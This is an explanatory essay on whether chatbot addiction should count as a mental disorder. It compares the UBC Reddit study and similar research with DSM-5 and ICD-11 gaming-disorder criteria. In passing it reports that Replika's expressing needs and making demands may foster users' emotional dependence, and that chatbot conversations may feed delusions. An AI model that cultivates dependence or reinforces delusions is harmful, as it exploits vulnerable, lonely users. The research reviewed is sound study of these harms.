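# Should addiction to AI chatbots be recognised as a mental illness?

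## The May 2026 claim and what psychiatry counts as an addiction

Chatbot addiction is a proposed condition in which a person loses control over their use of an AI chatbot and suffers harm from it. An AI chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. People use ChatGPT and Claude for general purposes, from homework to medical worries, while services such as Character.AI let them talk with fictional characters or a simulated friend or partner. Chatbot addiction is not a diagnosis in either of psychiatry's two main catalogues of mental disorders, the American Psychiatric Association's manual (DSM-5-TR in its current edition) and the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11).

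In early May 2026 the Daily Mail, a British newspaper, claimed in a headline that health experts wanted AI addiction classed as a mental illness. The story drew on a University of British Columbia (UBC) study of 334 Reddit entries by people who called themselves addicted to chatbots or feared that they were. The researchers behind the study did not have medical expertise, and they did not want a new diagnosis.

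### Who asked for a diagnosis

In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined why people become addicted to chatbots, which symptoms they report and what forms the problem takes. The "genie" stands for a product that gives users exactly what they want for almost no effort. They presented the work in April 2026 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. Karen Shen, the first author, is a doctoral student in electrical and computer engineering, and Dongwook Yoon, the senior author, is an associate professor of computer science. The three people who sorted the Reddit entries into themes all had backgrounds in computer science, and one had also studied microbiology and immunology.

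These are reasonable qualifications for studying how a chatbot's design keeps people talking. But deciding that a pattern of behaviour is a mental disorder is a clinical judgement, and Shen and colleagues do not claim to have made it. They write that follow-up studies with experts could refine and test their findings.

The researchers' claims are still fairly strong. They call chatbot addiction "an emergent subtype of behavioral addiction", say they have evidence that it is a distinct phenomenon, and hope their results will inform future prevention, diagnosis and treatment. They also warn that avoiding overpathologisation, the treating of ordinary behaviour as a disorder, can lead to the opposite error of leaving real problems undiagnosed, which also hurts people. That warning is about as close as they come to the headline's claim. They don't propose an entry in either manual or a threshold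 for diagnosis.

UBC publicised the study on 27 April, about a week before the headline. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) described AI addiction as "not yet a clinical diagnosis", which hints that it might become one. Yoon went further, calling AI addiction "a growing problem causing many harms" and complaining that some researchers deny it is a real issue. But neither Yoon nor Shen asked for a new diagnosis. The proposed remedies were changes to the product, such as reminders within the chat that the bot is not human, and better public understanding of AI. Yoon told CTV News that safety regulation could push companies towards content moderation, safer design and user education. In CP24's *‘It’s just been my best friend’* (2026), Shen said that users' symptoms resembled those of more established behavioural addictions, and that developers, lawmakers and users share the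 responsibility for safe use.

Retellings can exaggerate a claim like this. Practice Business' *AI Addiction*, written for managers of British GP practices and adapted from an article on the website Unilad, opens with "health experts" who fear a behavioural addiction that "could warrant clinical recognition". The only expert it names is Yoon, whose name it misspells and whose field it omits, though it does say that AI addiction has no formal recognition. Neuroscience News made a smaller error when it reprinted the university's text under its own summary. UBC had written that one person described chest pain when away from the chatbot, but the summary attributed this to "users".

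Doctors had written about chatbots and mental health before the study came out, and their recommendations were more modest. Susan Shelmerdine and Matthew Nour wrote in The BMJ in December 2025 about people who turn to chatbots for company and emotional support. They suggested that clinicians treat problematic chatbot use as a risk factor and ask about it gently, according to Health Tech World's *Experts issue warning over AI chatbot mental health impact* (2025). They also strongly emphasised reducing loneliness, according to *Experts warn of a generation learning to form emotional bonds*, from the journal's publisher, BMJ Group. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) recommended that psychiatrists consider a chatbot's influence whenever a patient's symptoms first appear or get worse. Its author also discussed treating compulsive use and, finding no guidance, suggested borrowing from the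 treatment of other behavioural addictions.

Some of this medical writing concerns "AI psychosis", a label people apply to delusions that chatbot conversations may feed or worsen. Fortune (2026) describes Danish research on such delusions. Experts interviewed in TechRadar's *Do you have 'AI psychosis'?* thought the label potentially misleading. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, whereas addiction is a loss of control over a behaviour, and a person can have either without the other.

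Some psychiatrists may still favour a diagnosis, and a sloppy headline is not an argument against one. Whether chatbot addiction deserves recognition depends on what psychiatrists require before they call any behaviour an addiction.

### Addiction without a drug

The medical idea of addiction comes from drug and alcohol use. *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction?* describes a person with an addiction as someone who has lost control over their use of a substance, keeps using it despite the damage, and puts it ahead of other rewards and activities. A behavioural addiction is the same pattern with an activity in place of the substance. The psychiatrist Isaac Marks wrote of "non-chemical addictions" in 1990, and in 2013 the American Psychiatric Association moved gambling from the impulse-control problems in its diagnostic manual to the chapter on drugs and alcohol.

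Reinforcement is the usual explanation for how an activity can become addictive without a drug. People repeat behaviour that brings something pleasant (positive reinforcement) or relieves something unpleasant (negative reinforcement). Someone might open a chatbot because its compliments feel good, and later because an evening without it feels lonely. The second motive can outlast the first, which helps explain why people continue doing things they no longer much enjoy. Shen and colleagues found both motives in the Reddit entries they analysed. But both are also present in ordinary habits, so reinforcement explains how an addiction could develop without showing that one has.

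To tell the two apart, researchers often use six components that the psychologist Mark Griffiths set out in 2005 as common to behavioural addictions. Shen and colleagues used them to sort the symptoms in their study. The chatbot examples below are invented.

- Salience: the activity dominates a person's thoughts and behaviour. A user plans the next conversation all through a lecture.
- Mood modification: the person uses the activity to change how they feel, for a thrill or for relief.
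- Tolerance: the person needs more of the activity to get the same effect. Half an hour of roleplay used to be satisfying, and now three hours are not.
- Withdrawal: the person feels distress or bodily discomfort when something stops or prevents the activity, for instance when the service goes down for a night.
- Conflict: the activity interferes with work, study, relationships or other parts of life.
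- Relapse: the person tries to cut down and slides back. They delete the app on Sunday and reinstall it on Tuesday.

Some of these are far more worrying than others. Plenty of people use music to change their mood, and anyone in the first weeks of a love affair would score highly on salience. Conflict and relapse are harder to explain away. The authors of *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* go as far as their title suggests, for social media at least. Shen and colleagues, for their part, found self-reports matching five of the six components but no tolerance in the traditional sense of ever more time spent. (Practice Business nonetheless offered its readers "increasing time spent using AI tools" as a sign to look for.)

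Griffiths' model describes what addictions have in common, but it lacks the criteria a clinician needs to diagnose a patient, such as a minimum duration or level of damage. Those criteria are in the diagnostic manuals.

### The rules for gaming

Video gaming is the nearest precedent. Like chatbot use, it is legal, mostly harmless, and involves a commercial product used on a screen. The two manuals set different criteria for gaming disorder and give it different official status.

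The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's 2013 manual, lists nine criteria for internet gaming disorder, and a person must meet at least five within 12 months to qualify. The association did not adopt it as an official diagnosis. According to *Co-occurrences of substance use and other potentially addictive behaviors*, the disorder is in Section III of the manual, as a potentially addictive behaviour that needs further research. Gambling is the only behavioural addiction the manual fully recognises.

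The World Health Organization (WHO) went further and made gaming disorder a diagnosis in ICD-11. WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three features: impaired control over gaming, increasing priority for gaming over other interests and daily activities, and continuing or escalating gaming despite negative consequences. The pattern must also cause significant impairment in personal, family, social, educational, occupational or other important areas of life, and it would normally have been evident for at least 12 months.

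In ICD-11, as quoted by the medical news site HCPLive, impaired control over gaming covers its onset, frequency, intensity, duration, termination and context. Someone who can always stop after an hour but cannot help starting during meetings would have a problem with onset and context. The behaviour may be continuous or episodic, and clinicians may diagnose gaming disorder after less than 12 months when the symptoms are severe.

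The table sets the nine DSM-5 criteria beside the other two lists. The matches are approximate.

| DSM-5 criterion for internet gaming disorder | Closest of Griffiths' components | Closest ICD-11 requirement for gaming disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation | Salience | Increasing priority, in part |
| Withdrawal symptoms | Withdrawal | None |
| Tolerance | Tolerance | None |
| Loss of control | Relapse | Impaired control |
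| Loss of other interests | Salience and conflict | Increasing priority |
| Continued excessive use despite known problems | Conflict | Continuation despite negative consequences |
| Deceiving others about the amount | None | None |
| Escapism | Mood modification | None |
| Functional loss (damage to work, study or relationships) | Conflict | Significant impairment |

As the gaps in the right-hand column show, a gamer can meet every ICD-11 requirement without tolerance, withdrawal or any wish to escape a bad mood. If WHO applied the same requirements to chatbot use, the absence of tolerance in the UBC study would not count against a diagnosis. Under the DSM-5 list of nine criteria, a person without tolerance could still meet the required five from the other eight.

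Under the DSM-5 rule, there are 256 ways to meet five or more of the nine criteria, and 93 of them do not include loss of control. Two people who each meet five criteria may have only one in common. ICD-11 requires all three of its features, plus impairment. So a person could reach the DSM-5 threshold through preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, deception and escapism, but not meet the ICD-11 definition of gaming disorder because they can stop when they decide to. Anyone who proposes to diagnose chatbot addiction "on the model of gaming" would have to specify whether they mean the DSM-5 or the ICD-11 definition.

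However one counts, these are demanding standards, and WHO notes that studies suggest gaming disorder affects only a small proportion of people who play.

### The category for everything else

ICD-11 also has a category for addictive behaviours that it does not name. *Alcohol, Drugs and Addictive Behaviors in ICD-11* (Saunders, 2025) lists two specific behavioural diagnoses, gambling disorder and gaming disorder, followed by a residual category called "other specified disorders due to addictive behaviours" (6C5Y). The residual category has no list of behaviours or criteria of its own, and a clinician who uses it has to specify the behaviour.

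ICD-11's definition of disorders due to addictive behaviours gives some guidance. The psychiatrist Naomi Fineberg, in a contribution to *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11*, describes them as clinically significant syndromes that come with distress or dysfunction. Their core features are losing control over the behaviour, putting it before other activities, and continuing or escalating it despite harm. A patient whose chatbot use fitted that description could, on the face of it, receive the code 6C5Y today.

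Because the category has no list of qualifying behaviours, almost any absorbing pastime could be placed in it. Brand et al. (2020) therefore proposed tests that a behaviour should pass before it is included. One is that self-reports, clinical interviews, surveys, behavioural experiments and, where they exist, biological studies should suggest that the behaviour involves the same mechanisms as other addictions. Brand et al. found varying degrees of support for including problematic pornography use, buying and shopping, and the use of social networks. They did not consider chatbots, as they were writing more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. Potenza (2025), in *Online Behavioral Addictions*, still gives social media as the example of an online behaviour that may belong in the category.

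The UBC study supplies one type of evidence for the test on mechanisms, self-reports from anonymous posts. That is a start, and about what one would expect for such a new technology.

The existence of 6C5Y also makes the phrase "classed as a mental illness" ambiguous. It could mean that chatbot addiction has its own entry and diagnostic requirements in ICD-11, as gaming disorder does. It could mean that the DSM lists it as a condition for further study, which would amount to a request for research. Or it could mean that a psychiatrist has used 6C5Y to diagnose one patient's chatbot use as a disorder, which requires no change to either manual.

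### Heavy use, dependence and addiction

No number of hours appears in any of these requirements. An invented example shows why.

Maya and Tom each spend four hours a day with a chatbot. Maya is a translator and spends two of those hours checking terms and drafts with it. In the evening she uses it to write a long fantasy story, which she looks forward to and thinks about on the bus. When friends ring, she closes the laptop. In August she spent a week in a cottage with no signal, where she read novels and missed the story a bit. She delivers her work on time and sleeps well.

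Tom is a student. He talks to a companion chatbot that plays his girlfriend, from eleven at night until three in the morning. He has deleted the app six times and has never lasted a week without it. He has given up football. He sleeps through his morning classes, has failed two courses, and kept using the chatbot after his tutor warned him that he might lose his place. This has lasted fourteen months.

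If the ICD-11 criteria for gaming disorder are applied to chatbot use, Tom meets every requirement. The six deletions point to impaired control, the football and the sleep to increasing priority, and the tutor's warning to continuation despite negative consequences. The failed courses show functional impairment, and fourteen months is long enough to meet the duration requirement. Maya meets none of these requirements, and on the DSM-5 list she might meet two of the five criteria she would need: preoccupation and, at a stretch, escapism. Tom meets four DSM-5 criteria, which are loss of control, lost interests, continued use despite known problems and functional loss. Few people would doubt that he also meets a fifth, preoccupation.

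Time spent is a reason to ask further questions, but it cannot by itself distinguish Maya from Tom, so a survey that measures only hours cannot do so either. Maya would still have no disorder if she spent six hours a day on her story during a holiday. Tom would be hardly better off if he cut down to two hours but spent them between three and five in the morning and kept failing. How long the problem has lasted does affect the diagnosis. If Tom's trouble had begun only three months ago, a clinician would normally hold back from diagnosing him unless the symptoms were severe.

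"Dependence" is also confusing, because it has both a technical and a loose meaning. In ICD-11, as Saunders explains, substance dependence is the most severe of four central diagnoses for drug and alcohol use, above hazardous use, a single harmful episode and a harmful pattern of use. People who write about chatbots often use the word only to mean that a person relies on one. Emotional dependence, for example, is reliance on a chatbot for comfort or company, which may or may not be harmful. Shen and colleagues observe that chatbot addiction has no consensus definition, but that most definitions involve excessive dependence to the point of negative consequences. Without the requirement of negative consequences, the definition would include many people who benefit from using a chatbot.

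Doug Kitchen, a 65-year-old solar farm operator in a small town in Alberta, may be one of them. In the article that CP24 carried, he told CTVNews.ca that he turned to a chatbot in 2024, after his marriage had ended and when he had no friends or family nearby. His use kept growing. Kitchen believes that he would probably have taken his own life without the chatbot, calls it his best friend, and intends to keep using it indefinitely. He also says that he is likely addicted and does not see that as a bad thing.

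His calling it an addiction is not enough to meet the standards above. He described heavy reliance and rising use, but no failed attempt to cut down and no damage to his work or health. A psychiatrist would want to know more, especially whether the chatbot provides something that was missing from his life or has since made it harder for him to get that from other people.

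## What self-described addicts report

Kitchen told his story to a journalist, but other people who think they are addicted to a chatbot have posted theirs under pseudonyms on Reddit, a discussion site divided into topic forums called subreddits. Shen and colleagues collected 334 of these accounts for the UBC study. How much we can conclude from them depends a good deal on how the researchers found them.

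### Finding and sorting the entries

The researchers first searched Google for Reddit pages containing "AI", "chatbot" and "addiction". They read roughly the first 30 results, noting which subreddits appeared and which other words people used for the problem. They then added "hooked", "dependence", "obsession", "reliance" and "LLM" (short for large language model, the technology behind these chatbots) to their search terms. A second search with the longer list brought the total to 15 subreddits, but they later dropped r/singularity because it had few relevant posts.

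They kept posts written between the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the end of April 2025. A language model then ranked each forum's posts by how closely their meaning matched a query. The query was "addiction" for forums about AI and a description of AI chatbots for forums about addiction. The lead investigator read the top 100 posts from each forum and removed the irrelevant ones, and the team added up to three popular comments per post. This produced 794 posts and comments, which the researchers call entries.

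Three coders sorted the entries into themes. They did the first 50 together, to work out what the themes should be, and then coded another 85 separately to see how well they agreed. A plain percentage of agreement would flatter them, since people who tick boxes at random also agree some of the time. Fleiss's kappa, a statistic that works for three or more coders, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

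Here $P_o$ is the coders' observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement was no better than chance, and 1 means it was perfect. If two coders ticking at random would agree half the time, a kappa of 0.69 would mean that they agreed on about 85% of their decisions, and 0.78 would mean 89%.

The coders reached a kappa of 0.69 on the 85 entries. Many of their disagreements were about people who discussed chatbot addiction in general without saying that they had the problem themselves. The team therefore decided to count only self-reports, and kappa rose to 0.78 on 78 new entries. The change was sensible, but some of the improvement probably came from removing difficult cases, and the coders may not have become any better at recognising symptoms. Kappa also measures only consistency, so three people with similar training can score highly while applying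 the same wrong label.

The researchers then divided the remaining 581 entries among themselves, so nearly three-quarters of the 794 entries apparently had only one reader each. In all, 334 entries qualified as self-reports.

### The symptoms, counted two ways

Only 197 of the 334 entries mentioned any symptom, and the published percentages are shares of those 197. The last column of the table gives the percentages recalculated for all 334.

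| Symptom | Entries | Share of the 197 with any symptom | Share of all 334 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | 109 | 55% | 33% |
| Conflict | 63 | 32% | 19% |
| Emotional dysregulation (difficulty managing feelings) | 47 | 24% | 14% |
| Relapse | 45 | 23% | 13% |
| Withdrawal | 38 | 19% | 11% |
| Mood modification | 28 | 14% | 8% |
| Cognitive change, such as worse writing | 24 | 12% | 7% |
| Personality change | 6 | 3% | 2% |
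| Dreams of relapsing | 2 | 1% | 1% |

With the larger denominator, the share of entries showing salience falls from more than half to a third, and the share showing conflict falls from a third to less than a fifth. In 137 entries (41%), people called their use addictive or feared it was, but described nothing the coders recognised as a symptom.

The right-hand column is the better guide to how often self-described addicts volunteered each complaint, because it includes the people who volunteered none. It probably underestimates how many writers had each symptom, since someone who writes two lines asking how to delete an account may have plenty of symptoms and mention none of them. Neither column gives the rate of symptoms among people addicted to chatbots.

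The overlap between symptoms is more interesting than any single row. Tom, the invented student in the previous section, was a convincing case because he had repeatedly failed to stop (relapse) and his life was suffering for it (conflict). Only 45 of the 334 entries reported relapse, so at most 45 could have reported both, and the true number may be much smaller.

Some accounts are still hard to dismiss. The person with the chest pain, whom UBC's press material mentioned, reported all of Griffiths' components except tolerance. They kept trying to return to old hobbies but opened the chatbot instead. They deleted the app and then downloaded it again. Nothing else excited them any more, and when they weren't chatting they felt stress that only the chatbot relieved.

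Another user started using Character.AI to escape a lonely, stressful job. They later left the job, but the chatbot use continued, along with ruined sleep, several failed attempts to quit, and a loss of interest in reading and writing. This counts against the idea that heavy use is always a response to a bad situation and fades once the situation improves. However, it is one person's account, and they may have had other troubles they did not mention.

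### The genie and the three types

Shen and colleagues explain the attraction with their idea of the AI Genie, which has three parts. Chatbots offer a practically limitless supply of topics, characters and conversations. Users can shape what they get, down to the plot and the tone, and they only have to type a request. One user could not stop thinking about how to continue the countless stories they had begun.

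The entries give this idea some support. In 93 of the entries that the researchers assigned to a type, users blamed a feature of the product. They named customisation in 32 of these and the chatbot's limitless nature in 27. But millions of people use the same chatbots without trouble. The idea describes why chatbots are appealing. Finding out why only some people lose control would require comparing them with untroubled users.

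The researchers also grouped the entries by how people used the chatbot. The largest group, which they call Escapist Roleplay, has 125 entries. These users become absorbed in fictional worlds they build with the chatbot, often around a television character or celebrity, and come to prefer those worlds to their own lives. One user had struggled for years with maladaptive daydreaming, which means fantasising so much that it interferes with everyday life. On Character.AI they found a bot modelled on a public figure they already daydreamed about, and the daydreaming became far more intense. They built a perfect world where they controlled everything and no problems existed.

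That user was not unusual. Of the 45 Escapist Roleplay entries that gave background to the problem, 22 mentioned maladaptive daydreaming. For these people, the chatbot seems to have fed a habit they already had, which makes it harder to say they have a new condition.

Pseudosocial Companion, with 86 entries, covers people who become attached to a chatbot as if it were a friend, partner or relative. One user had moved away, withdrawn from society and gone years without kindness from another person. The chatbot made them feel loved. They cried at its replies and wondered why people had refused them what a machine offered. Loneliness came up in 23 of the 40 companion entries that gave any background. A few users also liked being able to say terrible things to something they could not hurt.

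The third type, Epistemic Rabbit Hole, has only 13 entries. These users compulsively ask questions, with each answer leading to another, and often tell themselves that they are being productive. One user said that AI search had damaged their attention span more than Instagram, Reddit or YouTube had. They decided to stop when they noticed a headache, brain fog and an inability to keep up an internal monologue, which years of gaming and web surfing had never caused. When they tried to stop, they still wanted to look things up.

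In another 23 entries, the compulsive use was sexual. The researchers treat sexual use as something that can occur within any of the three types, not as a fourth type. One person reinstalled an app in a doctor's waiting room for 25 minutes of masochistic roleplay, then deleted it, feeling guilty and sick.

The typology is helpful as a description because it corrects the common assumption that the problem is all about artificial girlfriends and boyfriends, and it separates people who might need quite different help. But 110 of the 334 entries have no type, so Shen and colleagues' statement that most cases are Escapist Roleplay is true only of the 224 they could classify (56%), not of the whole set (37%). Roleplay and companionship also overlapped, and the coders had to discuss many of the overlapping entries to decide which type was the main one.

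Some of the reported differences between the types follow from their definitions. The researchers used correspondence analysis, which plots categories on a map so that those that tend to occur together lie close to each other. The companion type was close to intimate relationships as a reason for use, and the rabbit-hole type was close to information seeking. Both results are unsurprising, since coders put an entry in the companion type, for example, because the user was emotionally attached to a chatbot. The links with loneliness and daydreaming are more informative because they don't follow from the definitions.

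### How people tried to stop

In 79 entries, users rated a method they had tried for cutting down or quitting. The most common was reducing or stopping use, often by deleting the app or account, which the researchers call "breaking the habit". It helped in 13 entries and failed in 15. One user had repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and chats but still could not stop.

Substitutes did much better among the roleplayers. Some turned to hobbies, and others to activities that offer something close to the pull of the chatbot: writing the stories themselves, drawing, joining fan communities, roleplaying with other people or playing video games. In 18 of 19 entries they found this helpful. One user suggested picking hobbies to match the characters, so that someone whose stories featured chefs would try new recipes. (Video games are an awkward remedy, given that uncontrolled gaming is itself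 a diagnosis in ICD-11.)

Spending more time with real people helped in all four companion entries that mentioned it, but in none of the three roleplay entries. One of the four companion users, who had gone years without kindness, deleted the app for good, contacted old friends and made new ones.

This pattern is plausible, and a therapist might reasonably keep it in mind, but it is very weak evidence. Randomly shuffling the four good and three bad ratings among the seven entries would produce a split this neat only once in 35 tries. But the researchers had many strategies and three types to compare, and with that many comparisons, a few neat splits will turn up by luck. If just one of the four companion users had reported failure, the chance of such a clean pattern would have been about one in nine.

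The people who rated a strategy are also an unusual group. Someone who has just relapsed has more reason to post than someone who deleted the app and never thought about it again, but people also enjoy announcing a success. The entries don't show which tendency is stronger, so the count of 13 against 15 can't be used to estimate how often quitting works. No one followed these users to see whether the benefit lasted, either. Shen and colleagues rightly call the results exploratory.

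### What the search built in

The larger claim is that these experiences amount to a distinct form of behavioural addiction, but the way the researchers chose the entries was bound to produce a sample that looked something like addiction. They searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", and counted a result as relevant if it discussed chatbot use in a way that fitted definitions of behavioural addiction. They then drew their list of symptoms largely from the literature on addiction.

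The search mostly missed people who would describe the same behaviour in other words. A man who talks to a chatbot for five hours a night but thinks of himself as depressed, or as a keen hobbyist, probably would not have written a post that it could find. So the researchers could not test whether "addiction" describes heavy users better than "loneliness" or "depression" does.

Some of the 334 people plainly meant more by "addicted" than people do when they say it about a television series. They reported deleting an app again and again, or staying up with bots until the early morning before a shift at work, and the search did not select for such reports.

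Nobody examined these people, whereas a clinician would want to know how long the trouble had lasted, what else was going on and perhaps what the family had noticed. Of the 86 entries that were classified by type and gave any background, 26 mentioned mental health problems. In those cases the chatbot use might be the main disorder, a symptom of another disorder or a way of coping with one, and a reader can rarely tell which from a Reddit post.

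The entries also can't be counted as separate people, because one user can write a post and several comments. Replies under the same post may echo each other, and the researchers acknowledge that selecting the top comments favours popular opinions.

Shen and colleagues say they used Reddit because the problem is new and cases are relatively rare, which makes forums a good place to find a variety of them. They add that pseudonyms may make people more candid about sensitive subjects, and that reading existing posts is less likely to distress people than questioning them. This is a good defence of the method. If one user in several hundred were in serious trouble, a random survey of a thousand users would find only a handful, and hardly any with unusual patterns such as the rabbit hole. Doctors often first learn of a rare condition from reports on a few patients. But unlike researchers reading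 posts, the doctors who write those reports have examined the patients, and they usually describe what other explanations they considered.

The same reasoning limits what the researchers can claim. They present their results as a reply to critics who see too little evidence that chatbots cause people real trouble. The 63 entries describing conflict show that some people report such trouble, but they are less convincing to a critic who wants confirmed impairment or evidence that the chatbot was responsible.

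Users did not report tolerance in the usual sense. Some mentioned spending longer with chatbots, but a more prominent change was that they used them more widely. They opened several conversations at once, handed over more kinds of task, or began to seek emotional support as well as information. Shen and colleagues suggest that this broadening is a form of tolerance that time-based definitions would miss. They cite earlier research in which gamers rarely spoke of needing more hours but did talk about chasing new rewards, achievements or stories to feel satisfied. They also note that outside limits, such as parental monitoring, can stop people from increasing their hours even if they want to.

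Broader use alone does not show tolerance, because people also find new uses for a product when they discover that it is useful. Someone might buy a smartphone to make calls, for example, and end up using it for maps, banking and photographs. Evidence of tolerance would have to show that people added new uses because the old ones had stopped satisfying them. The entries might contain such accounts, but the researchers do not report how many.

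### Teenagers on Character.AI

Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025) used the same six components and did report tolerance. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* analysed posts from the Character.AI subreddit, which has more than 2.5 million members. The researchers searched posts from January 2023 to early April 2025 for terms such as "addict", "obsess" and "I can't live without". A language model picked out the posts that seemed to come from users aged 13 to 17, and the researchers checked these by hand and kept 318, from 291 accounts. Nobody verified the users' ages, and the model's instructions let it accept an age that a post only implied.

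The most common complaint, in 60 posts (19%), was frustration at being unable to stop. In 40 posts (13%), teenagers said they put the chatbot ahead of everything else. One used it during breaks and lunchtimes and had skipped classes for it. In 24 posts they described losing relationships or becoming more isolated, and in 15 (5%) they described quitting and then going back.

The researchers coded tolerance in two ways. In 13 posts, teenagers said that their use had started innocently and become serious, and in five they described an increase in use. Only the second resembles the traditional meaning of tolerance, and even then a user may report more hours without saying that fewer hours no longer had the same effect. One wrote of 89 hours of screen time in a week, which is alarming but shows heavy use rather than tolerance. The two teams differ mostly over what to call tolerance, and neither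 found many people who clearly described it.

Similar choices affect the other symptoms. In the teenage study, the largest group of posts counted as withdrawal was 22 by users upset about changes to the site. One teenager was afraid to sleep before an update in case their chatbot lover was gone by morning, and had been crying and pleading with it not to leave. Others disliked the new filters. The first sounds like fear of losing someone and the second like an ordinary complaint about a product, and neither is quite the distress of a person who has stopped using something and craves it. The conflict category includes shame and worry about one's own use as well as actual damage. That may partly explain why conflict ranked first among the teenagers, while salience ranked first in the UBC study.

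Some of the same posts may also appear in both studies, because both teams read Reddit over much the same period and many of the UBC entries concern Character.AI. This possible overlap makes the agreement between the studies weaker evidence.

Namvarpour and colleagues found that when teenagers gave a reason for starting to use chatbots, it was more often emotional than playful. They mentioned coping with stress or distress in 39 posts, loneliness in 24, creative writing and roleplay in 10, and boredom in 8. The researchers had searched for posts about overuse, so these counts don't show that most teenagers turn to chatbots in distress.

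Some users left because they realised the habit was harming them. Others gradually stopped when they found something better to do, with 18 posts mentioning new friends, a relationship or other demands on the user's time. One teenager saw no point in roleplaying with a bot after getting a boyfriend. In 17 posts, users said they left because the site had become too censored, and one user gave up in irritation when it started blocking hugs.

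These departures suggest that some teenagers used the chatbot to fill a gap in their lives and stopped when the gap closed or the product got worse. That does not look much like recovery from an addiction, and it would be a reason for caution about diagnosing a 15-year-old in the middle of a bad term. But others kept deleting the app and reinstalling it whenever they felt low, and they may need help precisely because no boyfriend or new group of friends has turned up.

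### Larger samples and different starting points

In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), from the same university, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They narrowed 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities to 3,930 that a language model had judged likely to come from teenagers, then grouped these into seven overlapping themes. The largest theme, with 1,730 posts, covers guilt, stigma, trouble at school, excessive screen time and loss of control.

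That is 44% of the posts, but even with the larger sample, the figure does not measure how common such trouble is. The researchers' filter gave extra points to posts that combined attachment with distress, or overuse with recovery, and they told the model to look for passages about dependence and difficulty stopping. They say their results are neither an estimate of prevalence nor a clinical assessment.

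The study is valuable for the variety of its cases. One teenager was doing well in several hard classes but took no pleasure in it, because they were still thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke. A survey of grades alone would have missed this. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school, as though it would hurt the chatbot, despite knowing that the chatbot was not real. But other users had rehearsed with a chatbot before telling a crush how they felt, or had tried out pronouns in a chat and learned something about themselves. Any proposal to treat intense use as a disorder has to account for these cases too.

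A language model can also classify too much as addiction. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, used one to sort posts from two subreddits, r/ChatbotAddiction and r/AIDangers. They report that "self-regulation difficulties", which include addiction, relapse and coping, made up 38.57% of posts. They collected 2,428 posts, but the percentage is a share of the 1,185 that their categories add up to. It also depends heavily on how many posts came from each forum, as one is for people who want to quit chatbots and the other is largely about the dangers of AI to society. Their example phrases for the addiction theme include a user's remarks that they had deep conversations with a character they had created and that it felt comforting. Those remarks may show emotional dependence, but they don't describe a loss of control.

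*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes an earlier study in which Laestadius and colleagues also found signs of emotional dependence, in forum posts by users of Replika, a companion chatbot. Among other things, the chatbot's tendency to express needs and make demands of its own might encourage this dependence.

Researchers get different results when they start from a topic other than addiction. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of how Reddit users discuss romance with AI, reports a count of 85 for addiction, overreliance and mental health harm, and 200 for positive intimate relationships with chatbots. This sample leans towards happy users because it includes forums such as ReplikaLovers, where people go to celebrate their companions. A study could find almost any ratio of happy to unhappy users, depending on how many posts it took from fan forums and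 how many from quitting forums.

None of these researchers were clinicians assessing patients, but one group had people with clinical experience read the accounts. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, studied 185 reports sent to a support group, the Human Line Project, by people who believed a chatbot had harmed their own or someone else's mental health. The readers found compulsive chatbot use in 24 reports (13%) and apparent delusions in 102 (55%). Compulsive use may have been more common than that, since the reports were brief and people could easily have left it out.

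The readers also found addiction hard to identify. Two of them rated each report, and they agreed on the addiction item 84% of the time. But most reports did not mention addiction, so they would have agreed on about two-thirds by chance, and their kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.52. The UBC coders' 0.78 is not directly comparable, because it covers all their coding and was measured after they had narrowed the sample. Still, if people with clinical experience often disagree about whether a short written account describes an addiction, exact counts of symptoms taken from Reddit should be treated with caution.

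Morrin and colleagues also had reports from relatives, partners and friends, which the Reddit studies lack. A loss of insight came up in more of these reports than in users' own, by 38 percentage points. Most of these cases involved delusions, and people with a compulsive habit may see their situation more clearly. But a study of self-described addicts can include only people who have noticed a problem. A student who is failing his courses and insists that his chatbot use is fine would not appear in any of the Reddit samples unless a relative posted about him.

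## Whether the criteria for addiction fit chatbot use

Researchers disagree about what counts as addiction, so more accounts like these would not settle whether the people who wrote them are addicted. Some researchers regard deleting Character.AI and reinstalling it two days later as a sign of a new disorder. Others suspect that criteria borrowed from research on drugs and alcohol misclassify keen, lonely or depressed people as addicted.

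### Proposals for a new condition

In an early paper, *Addressing the Mental Health Implications of ChatGPT Dependency*, Garcia (2024) proposed a hypothetical "ChatGPT-Dependency Disorder" in people who depend excessively on ChatGPT for social interaction, decisions and emotional support. Garcia listed anxiety, depression and isolation as effects it could have "if it were to occur". Garcia wanted to prompt policymakers to consider the issue and did not claim to have identified anyone with the disorder.

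*Brainrot* (2026), a paper on addiction and the loss of skills as neglected risks of AI, summarises a bolder 2025 proposal that clinicians recognise compulsive use of generative AI (programs that produce text or images on request) as a behavioural addiction, "generative AI addiction syndrome". The proposed syndrome has three elements: gratifying replies that reinforce use, escape from stress or social anxiety, and anthropomorphism (treating the program as though it were human). The first two apply equally well to video games. Anthropomorphism is more particular to chatbots, but it doesn't obviously fit every case in the UBC study, because people who compulsively look things up may not feel that they are talking to anyone.

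They also argue that the syndrome is an addiction rather than obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) because the behaviour is compulsive, uncontrollable and distressing. But OCD has the same features, so they don't distinguish the two. The motive is usually a better guide. People with OCD perform a ritual to relieve anxiety, often without ever enjoying it, whereas an addiction normally begins with something rewarding. Someone who asks a chatbot forty times a night whether a mole is cancerous may well have OCD or health anxiety, and be using the chatbot for reassurance they would otherwise seek elsewhere.

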